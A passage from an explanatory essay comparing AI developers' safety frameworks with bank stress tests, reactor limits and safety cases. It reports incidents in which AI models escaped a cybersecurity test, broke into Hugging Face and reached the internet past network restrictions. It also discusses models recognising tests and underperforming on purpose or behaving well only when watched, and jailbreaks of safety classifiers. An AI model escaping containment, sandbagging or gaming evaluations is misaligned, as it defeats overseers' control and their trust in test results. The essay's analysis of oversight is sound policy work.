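A change that Anthropic made on 14 May 2025 looks like a relaxation by this test. It narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3, the company's next level of security, had to withstand. ASL-3 had previously excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, but the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, which few employees could affect. This may well be right, but Anthropic eased the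 requirement eight days before it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

The threshold for automated AI research is a harder case. Anthropic added one in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one covering the work of entry-level researchers and the other a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then revised this threshold again in April and July. Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly the main cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

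Doubling the pace means fitting two years' progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice that pace would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research.

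The July revision settled how to treat cases where AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to ninefold. They have doubled the pace, because two years of threefold progress now take one year (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count toward the threshold, because the trend might simply continue, and it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

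That reasoning makes sense if speed is the only danger, but in this example AI could also be doing a very large share of the research, including the safety research. Anthropic warns that systems at this threshold might produce much of the evidence used to assess their own risks. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers part of this problem. But the automated-research threshold also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report and when its promises to delay can apply, so a narrower definition postpones both.

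Anthropic revised the wording because the question had come up in discussion, which suggests that the earlier version could have supported the opposite answer. Unlike JPMorgan when it changed its model, Anthropic published the change and its reasons. Readers would learn more if it also stated in each risk report whether its models would have crossed the threshold under the previous wording.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was also revising its framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its thresholds. OpenAI had at least restricted Astra under the old rules first, and it said the revision would add safeguards during training. But OpenAI had already reserved the right in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards,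 whereas a bank can't raise its own counterparty limit because a rival has exceeded one.

### The stops of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026. Anthropic's entries in the table come from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by its chief executive.

| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Work on Astra without the new security controls | Until each activity met them |
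| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Break-in at Hugging Face; early evidence on Astra | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | One run, then all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
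| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; security and alignment work | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Misuse filters not yet good enough | General release of new frontier models | Until the filters improve |

The first OpenAI pauses followed a July incident in which its models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. But that threshold probably didn't prompt the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it must have begun by about 4 August, before the company concluded that Astra might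 be Critical. The threshold did clearly trigger the narrower restriction of 7 August. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September with its safeguards already in place, and released Astra two days later.

The August post also contained a rule much closer to a reactor's limit. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies a trigger, a deadline, the teams responsible and a response, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

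The rule failed its first known serious test a month later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that on 20 September a model in training got past the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). That is five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI then extended the stop to its other most capable models and announced this on 25 September.

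Before restarting training, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to test the system against further attacks. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming on 1 October. The conditions were sensible, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met them, whereas the NRC decides when a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit can restart.

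OpenAI has since built a central stop system, which it described in *Control Room*. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the stop system itself fails. Many nuclear reactors work on the same principle, with control rods that drop into the core if they lose power. OpenAI's system should prevent a repeat of the failed shutdown, though the 35 seconds start only once a person or program decides to intervene.

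Anthropic took longer to slow down. In August it said that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of November it had delayed its next pretraining run (the long first stage of training), though no incident had forced it to. It had also begun experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

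*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and other companies' work continue during the delay. The estimate suggests that a stop at one company gives the rest of the world very little extra time. It doesn't cover what Anthropic's security and alignment teams achieve in those six weeks, which could matter more than the postponement.

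Executives chose to make most of these stops at the time, and no measured ceiling required them. A company that pauses without being forced to is behaving better than its rules demand, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so again. A different chief executive, or the same one in a closer race, could decide otherwise. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't name a measurement that would show this. He now wants legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves. If such a law passed, a developer could no longer change the ceiling on its own.

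## Stress testing and red-teaming

A limit restrains the risks a company is taking today. To learn whether a system would survive much worse conditions, the company or its regulator can run a stress test. The test can be a calculation, as when a bank calculates its losses in a hypothetical recession, or a trial, as when an aircraft maker bends a real wing, sometimes until it breaks.

In a full stress test, someone other than the tested company chooses a severe scenario beforehand, and the company faces a consequence if it falls short of a set pass mark. A company that chooses its own scenario has an incentive to pick one it will survive. Without a pass mark, managers can call almost any result reassuring, and if failing has no consequence, they can admit the result is bad and carry on as before.

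### Bank stress tests

By early 2009 investors couldn't tell how much the largest American banks would lose on mortgages, so they assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) responded by testing 19 large institutions. Barr (2025), now a Fed governor and then at the Treasury, describes the test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. The scenario was a deeper and longer recession than forecasters expected, with a further severe fall in house prices. Supervisors estimated each bank's losses and published the results bank by bank. Ten of the 19 had to raise a combined $75 billion, and nine of the ten found private investors within the six months allowed. The government stood ready to supply capital to any bank that couldn't, which made it much safer to publish bad news.

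The calculation itself is short. Banks measure capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count in full and very safe ones for little or nothing. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of these assets and $60 billion of capital, or 12%. In the scenario it loses $30 billion (6 points) and earns $10 billion (2 points):

12% − 6% + 2% = 8%

The legal minimum is 4.5%, so the bank survives with $17.5 billion to spare.

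The Fed has run the test every year since 2011. It projects most losses with its own models instead of the banks', and unemployment in the scenario must peak at 10% or more, which makes the test relatively harsher in good times. At first, the Fed could restrict the dividends of a bank that failed the test. Since 2020, it has used the results to set each bank's capital requirement through a "stress capital buffer", which equals the projected fall in the bank's capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends, and is at least 2.5%. In the example, the bank's capital ratio falls by 4 points. If its planned dividends come to half a point, its buffer is 4.5% and it must hold 9% in normal times, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. Below that, it faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

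Since the crisis, large banks have raised their main capital ratio from roughly 5% to 12% or more. Barr attributes part of the increase to the stress test, but tougher Basel rules arrived in the same years, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### Handing out the questions

In December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should let the public comment on the models and scenarios it uses to set binding requirements. The complaint is reasonable, since an error in a secret model could cost a bank billions of dollars and nobody outside the Fed could find it. The Fed largely conceded, and Barr has opposed the concessions at each step.

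Barr compares full disclosure to handing out the questions before an exam. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term insurance against a deep recession much like the one in the test. The insurance was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But it would have given little protection, because the price of renewing it would have soared as a recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with this trick, but banks that knew the models in detail could find many more like it. Barr also expects public comment to weaken the models over time, because banks will object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about whatever understates their risk.

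The worst precedent is the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies. Barr says it became formulaic and missed their growing risks. Both companies were still passing in early 2008, but the government had to take them over that September.

The Fed proposed new models in October 2025. Barr said in a statement that the models would have produced capital ratios about one percentage point higher in the 2024 or 2025 test (Federal Reserve, 2025). The bank in the example would have ended the recession with a capital ratio of 9% instead of 8%, and its capital requirement would have been $5 billion lower, without any change in its loans.

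In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider comments on its stress-test models. Barr, in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), dissented because this left the buffers at outdated levels. Because of the freeze, the June test had no immediate effect on any bank's requirement. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 points from 12.8%, and all the banks passed.

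The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models, and will average each bank's last two results. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements. Banks with large trading books will also face two market shocks instead of one, and the worse result will count.

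Averaging makes planning easier for banks, but it delays the penalty for taking more risk. If the bank in the example took on riskier loans and its projected fall doubled from 4 points to 8, its buffer would rise by only 2 points in the first year.

Barr would rather stop using the test to set capital, raise the fixed requirements to make up for it, and let supervisors vary the scenarios freely. Banks would then gain less by gaming the test. But they would also face no automatic consequence for a bad result, so the test's effect would depend on how willing supervisors were to act on it.

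### Starting from failure

An ordinary stress test estimates the loss that a given scenario would cause. In a reverse stress test, analysts start with the failure and work out what could cause it. The bank in the example would breach its minimum if it lost a net $37.5 billion, so its analysts would look for events that could cause that loss, alone or together, and then assess how plausible each one is. British regulators have required banks to run reverse stress tests since shortly after the 2008 crisis.

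Starting with a failure and asking what could cause it helps most when everyone is preparing for the wrong disaster. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of its bonds by an amount roughly equal to all its capital. The bank had grown too recently to be in the Fed's stress test, but the test would probably have missed the problem anyway, because the Fed's scenarios at the time assumed low interest rates. An analyst who started with the bank's failure would have had to consider the bonds and the depositors fairly early.

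Most AI developers' frameworks include no reverse stress test. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A reverse stress test takes little effort. A team could assume that someone had received unfiltered help with a biological weapon for a year without anyone noticing, and then list every way this could happen. An account type with both its filters and its logs turned off, which Anthropic had on its contractor platforms for eleven months, would belong near the top of the list.

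### Wings and reactors

Aviation regulators require the structure of a large airliner to hold for at least three seconds under 150% of the greatest load expected in service. The manufacturer usually shows this by pulling the wings of a full-size test aircraft upwards with cables or hydraulic jacks. The Boeing 777's wing broke at 154% in 1995. The Airbus A380's wing broke at about 147% in 2006, so Airbus had to strengthen the design before regulators would accept it.

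Engineers can generalize from a load test on an aircraft wing. A wing that holds at 150% of the maximum load expected in service will also hold at 120%, at least when it's new, and other wings built to the same design will behave in much the same way. But an AI safeguard that passes a hard test won't necessarily pass an easier one, because a filter that stops an expert's elaborate attack may let through a simple one that nobody thought of.

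Europe's reactor tests were less strict. After Fukushima, EU leaders called for stress tests of every nuclear plant in the union, and Switzerland and Ukraine joined in. Operators assessed their own plants, national regulators checked the work, and teams from other countries reviewed it. The tests covered earthquakes and floods beyond what each plant was designed for. They also covered a total loss of electricity or cooling, however unlikely that seemed, and included a calculation of how long the staff would have before the fuel was damaged. At four reactors, they would have less than an hour. Assuming the loss had already happened avoided the error in Fukushima's own risk studies, which left out the tsunami and therefore its consequences.

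The European reactor stress tests had no pass mark, and the European Commission concluded in 2012 that no reactor had to close. But it estimated that the improvements would cost between €10 billion and €25 billion. A test without a pass mark can still be worth running if regulators can order repairs based on the results. The European tests left deliberate attacks, the main subject of AI testing, to a separate group.

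### Testing what a model can do

Developers test a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately. In a capability evaluation, they give the model tasks related to a danger, such as answering questions about laboratory methods or breaking into a practice computer network. They often switch off its safeguards first to learn what it could do for someone who got past them.

OpenAI sets threshold scores in advance that may indicate that a model has reached a new risk tier. A score below the threshold can help rule the tier out, but a score above it doesn't prove that the model has reached the tier. OpenAI therefore also considers attacks by human experts, outside tests and the quality of the evaluations before making its own "holistic judgment".

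OpenAI treats these scores as the minimum a model can do, which makes it hard to justify using a low score to rule out a tier. A low score can do that only if it is so far below the tier's threshold that no better method of questioning the model would close the gap. The method can greatly affect the result. If a model solves a task on one in ten independent attempts, a user who tries ten times and can recognise a correct answer will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and letting the model reason step by step. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. It also extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush this work.

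A bank's stress test can overestimate or underestimate losses because it relies on a model of the economy. Capability tests mostly underestimate what an AI model can do, because testers can miss abilities it has. They rarely credit it with abilities it lacks, and the main exception is when test answers have leaked into its training data. This is a good reason to set the pass mark well below the dangerous level, as an engineer would to leave a safety margin.

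### Red-teaming and bug bounties

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. AI developers use it mainly on safeguards, looking for "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to give help it should refuse. A bug bounty offers outsiders money to find such failures. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and Anthropic runs a security bounty programme that excludes jailbreaks, as well as separate programmes for jailbreaks alone. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced testers to look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many dangerous questions instead of just one.

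These programmes can attract a lot of effort. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in a public challenge over eight days in February 2025. They had more than 300,000 chats with a demonstration version of Claude, and four teams shared $55,000 for getting past its filters.

In red-teaming, the number of attempts matters less than how skilled and varied the attackers are, and how long they have to work. If a reactor's pump starts 3,000 times in a row without failing, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 starts. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials.) The same calculation doesn't work for a filter that has stopped 3,000 attacks, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. They avoid what has already failed, and once one of them finds a method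 that works, everyone can use it repeatedly.

Anthropic has tried to automate some of that human effort. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all its bounty hunters together. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that it completed this work on 6 October. Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run from 20 April to 11 September against its classifiers for biological weapons, which check what users ask and what the model answers. Both were tested on the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 combinations and tied on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

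The best submission is a much harder standard to meet than an average one. But the 24 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because they reuse the same eight questions. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic plans to publish more detail, and it matters whether the system had information about the classifiers that the bounty hunters lacked.

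The result also measures the strength of the attack rather than the defence. Outperforming every bounty hunter reflects well on Anthropic's testing, but the filters remain vulnerable until the company fixes whatever the tool found. A well-funded attacker might also build a similar tool. Anthropic, however, can now test a new classifier thoroughly in two days, before releasing it. Dropping the bounties would still be a mistake, because hundreds of people with different habits are likely to try things that one automated system never would.

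In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) commits to protections at least as rigorous as today's but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". Attackers look for the weakest point in a safeguard. Gusts of wind don't adapt to a wing in this way, so an aircraft maker can promise that the wing will withstand 150% of the highest load expected in service.

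### Who sets the test

The table compares these tests on the features of a full stress test.

| | Severe conditions | Who chooses them | Pass mark | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank test | Deep recession, market shocks | The Fed, after public comment | 4.5% capital after losses | Capital requirement rises with projected losses |
| Airliner wing | 150% of the greatest expected load | Regulators | No failure for three seconds | No approval until the maker fixes the design |
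| European reactors | Extreme natural events; loss of power and cooling | European regulators | None | Recommended upgrades |
| OpenAI, capability evaluations | Tasks related to each danger | Mostly OpenAI | Scores set by OpenAI, then its judgement | More safeguards or no release, as OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic, automated red-teaming | Eight questions, three generations of classifier | Anthropic | Findings "more substantial" than the bounties' | Damage to its reputation |

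Anthropic wrote that missing its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre.

Government testers partly make up for developers' control over their own tests. Specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack companies' models before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave these testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, so that they could see how close each attack had come to succeeding and improve it. Anthropic was in daily contact with them at critical times, and it found that long collaborations uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

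Such access works a bit like the extra 50% load in a wing test. Real attackers can't normally see the scores, so a filter that withstands testers who can see them has some safety margin. The testers also choose their own attacks and have no product to sell.

But under this arrangement, Anthropic decides which systems the institutes see, how much to tell them, and what to do about their findings. Neither institute has a published pass mark. A bank, by contrast, can't decline the Fed's test or decide what the result means for its capital. Government testers therefore greatly improve the choice of attacks, but the developer still sets the pass mark and decides the consequences.

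### When the model recognises the test

Unlike an aircraft wing, some machines can detect when they are being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce their pollution until it was over. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed every laboratory test, but researchers exposed the problem by measuring the exhaust while driving.

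An AI model could learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to cheat. Test questions often look artificial, and training may reward a model for behaving well when it seems to be under observation. OpenAI's framework places a basic form of this in the lowest of its three tiers for loss of control, which includes models that can understand they are being evaluated, if prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed to. Stelling and colleagues list the concealment of dangerous capabilities as one reason AI companies can't simply learn from accidents as older industries did.

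A model that changed its behaviour during tests would undermine capability tests and tests of behaviour in different ways. If it deliberately did badly on a hacking test, its score would fall even further below its real ability. If it behaved well only when it noticed a test, its developer would overestimate its honesty, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by copying real work closely. However, a realistic test can do real damage, as when OpenAI's models broke out of one in July 2026. Developers can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen researchers did with cars.

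Researchers also test their evaluation methods by training a model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether the methods find it. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to thoroughly examine its alignment assessments (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) by 1 October, probably in this way. On 19 October it reported that it had done some of this work but less than intended, and it retired the goal while it reconsidered which goals were most useful. Anthropic was open about the shortfall, but its rules did not require it to finish the work.

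The work of testing assessments on deliberately planted flaws is worth finishing. If an assessment misses a planted flaw, a clean result on a new model means very little. If it finds the flaw, a clean result is more reassuring, but only to the extent that naturally occurring flaws are as easy to find as those researchers know how to make.

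## Safety cases: arguing in writing that a system is safe enough

Risk estimates and stress tests produce evidence, but someone still has to explain why it means that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is that explanation in writing. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

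### The parts of the argument

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the crew of this oil platform can survive a gas fire long enough to escape". In the argument, the writer breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why the large claim follows from them. Evidence, such as test results, maintenance records and estimated accident probabilities, supports the smallest claims. The writer also lists the assumptions that the case relies on without proof, such as that the sea is calm enough to launch the lifeboats.

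The scope of a safety case specifies which system the case covers and under what conditions. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too wide. Engineers then describe the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering its intended use rather than deliberate misuse.

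A safety case requires the operator to show that the platform as a whole is safe enough, even against dangers that no rule mentions. The operator carries the burden of proof, so missing evidence counts against it, and someone else decides whether the argument succeeds. Under a checklist, by contrast, the operator has done enough if an inspector finds that the platform has the equipment the rules require.

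Checklists are cheaper than safety cases, and it is harder for a company to persuade an inspector to waive one. They suit equipment that is much the same everywhere and has well-known dangers. Safety cases suit systems that are new or differ from one another, which is why they appeal to people who work on AI.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas leaked and exploded. Staff had switched the automatic fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and nobody could reach the controls. Pipelines from other platforms kept feeding the fire. Many of the crew waited in the accommodation block for an evacuation order that never came. The disaster killed 167 men.

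The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry. The energy secretary summarized Cullen's findings in Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly, found faults and successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, for some of them, but the system paid too little attention to how well Occidental managed safety. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the old approach as one set of rigid regulations for every installation, enforced by inspection. An inspector could record that Piper Alpha had fire pumps, but in a safety case Occidental would have had to argue that the pumps would start after an explosion, including on days when divers were in the water.

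Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The case had to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the crew's refuge and means of escape. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Operators would also audit themselves to confirm they were following their safety systems, and the regulator would check those audits.

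The government accepted the recommendations, and the new regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, as HSE noted in its evaluation of them. Cullen also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE, although he found no evidence that the department had put production before safety. British nuclear plants and large chemical sites already had to produce similar documents, but Piper Alpha made the safety case well known.

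Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for safety cases, because such disasters were also rare before 1988, and the industry made many other changes after the disaster.

### Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The Nimrod fleet's safety case, completed the year before, should have identified this danger.

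Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said that design changes since the 1960s had made it possible for fuel to touch pipes heated to 400 degrees. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, but people had come to regard leaks as normal.

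BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the safety case. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base took part, and very few knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

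Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people preparing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork to confirm that belief. Thirty years without such a fire was only weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet had been one in 50 each year, the fleet would still have had a 55% chance of going 30 years without one.

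The ministry team also helped to write the case that it accepted. Its outside adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, did not prevent the failure. Under Cullen's offshore system, by contrast, a separate regulator had to accept safety cases.

Having someone separate judge the safety case doesn't solve the problem completely. Cullen led another inquiry after a train collision killed 31 people at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999. British railways also used safety cases, which commonly had the same kind of failing as Nimrod's, though less extreme. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Other witnesses complained that consultants wrote the documents for operators, mainly to satisfy the regulations.

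Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable". His review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. He wanted the ministry to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to the 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*.

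### A claim about biological weapons

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Haddon-Cave has seen trees yards long, and he warns that complicated diagrams give readers false comfort. A small tree is enough to find the weak points in a claim about AI.

A developer that claims "this model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon" first has to define the terms. A novice might be someone with an undergraduate science degree and no laboratory experience. "Materially" might mean raising that person's chance of success by more than one percentage point over what it would be with a search engine and older models. The claim might cover the company's own products for the next six months. It does not cover trained microbiologists, so the developer needs a separate claim for them.

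Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (an alignment argument). The alignment argument matters less here because the danger comes from the user.

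The best evidence for the inability argument is a trial in which novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without. If 40 novices use the model and all fail, their true chance of success could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The developer would need about 300 failures and no successes to show that the chance was below 1%. The argument would also fail if the harmless task was harder than the real one, or if the novices used the model less skilfully than a determined attacker would.

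Anthropic has already said that it can no longer use quick biology tests to make a strong argument that the risk is low. A developer in this position needs the control argument, and every claim in the table has to be true.

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filters block dangerous requests and answers | Red-teaming and bug bounties | Someone finds a jailbreak and shares it |
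| The filters cover every way of using the model | A full list of products and account types, each tested | The list omits one |
| Staff stop anyone who gets through before they learn enough | Logs, and trials with staff posing as attackers | An attacker spreads innocent-looking questions over many accounts |
| Nobody steals the model's weights | Security tests | A thief runs the model without filters |

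If a reader is 95% sure of each of the four claims and the doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. The doubts may well be related. For example, the flag that turned off both filters and logs on Anthropic's contractor platforms made the first three claims false at once for the people using those platforms. A safety case might not have revealed the flag, but its author would have had to list every type of account and show that the filters worked on each.

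GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five practices that could supply evidence for a safety case. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, which supports an inability argument. They can train the model to refuse, monitor its use and restrict who has access, all of which support a control argument. Evaluations before release can test either argument.

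Long is doubtful that safety cases can work for advanced AI at all, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. The usual method does fit badly, since engineers normally specify the operating conditions and assume intended use. People can ask a general-purpose model almost anything, and a claim about weapons has to cover people who misuse the model. But a claim about one kind of user and one kind of weapon is much easier to support than the claim that a model is "safe", so developers could start with narrow claims.

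### What the developers have adopted

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to produce safety cases and consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation. Since then the companies have adopted parts of the method voluntarily.

OpenAI published its first guidelines on 28 September 2026, when it had stopped training its most capable models because one had reached the internet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can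 yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

Applying safety cases to training is an improvement, since several of the 2026 incidents happened before release. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, also warns that risks now emerge during development. But a safety case for a training run has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer can test the current version, but the results become less relevant as training continues. Haddon-Cave found a similar fault in military safety cases that described old aircraft as designed and ignored how they had aged. A developer could address this by making the case expire, for example after a set amount of further training or a sudden rise in test scores.

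In November OpenAI described how it applies safeguards at three stages. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research the model runs in an isolated environment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI tests the model's alignment and watches it closely once staff start using it. The safeguards for public release address large-scale misuse. The review before staff use is very important because a model working inside the company might have access to the company's code and research long before outsiders can test the model.

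Anthropic uses the phrase "strong argument" for much the same idea. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved too rigid, so it now describes what a developer should be able to argue. For basic biological and chemical weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that neither its products nor its weights, if stolen, would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is close to the claim in the example above, but it is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it but doesn't guarantee that it will. The company doesn't define "strong", and it concedes that developers may have very different views of what a good risk assessment is.

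Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing to a published safety case from a leading developer. They avoid some of the Nimrod safety case's faults. Anthropic's own experts write them, and the company promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", which is roughly what Haddon-Cave wanted from a Risk Case. Anthropic also promises either to keep its safeguards as described or to report noteworthy changes, so the document should stay in use after publication. But Haddon-Cave would probably have found the August report, at 186 pages, too long.

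Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its framework. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. It has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the critical capability levels for automated AI research.

### Who can refuse

Adopting the safety case document is easier than adopting the division of roles that Cullen wanted. The table compares the roles offshore and at the Ministry of Defence with those in the AI developers' policies.

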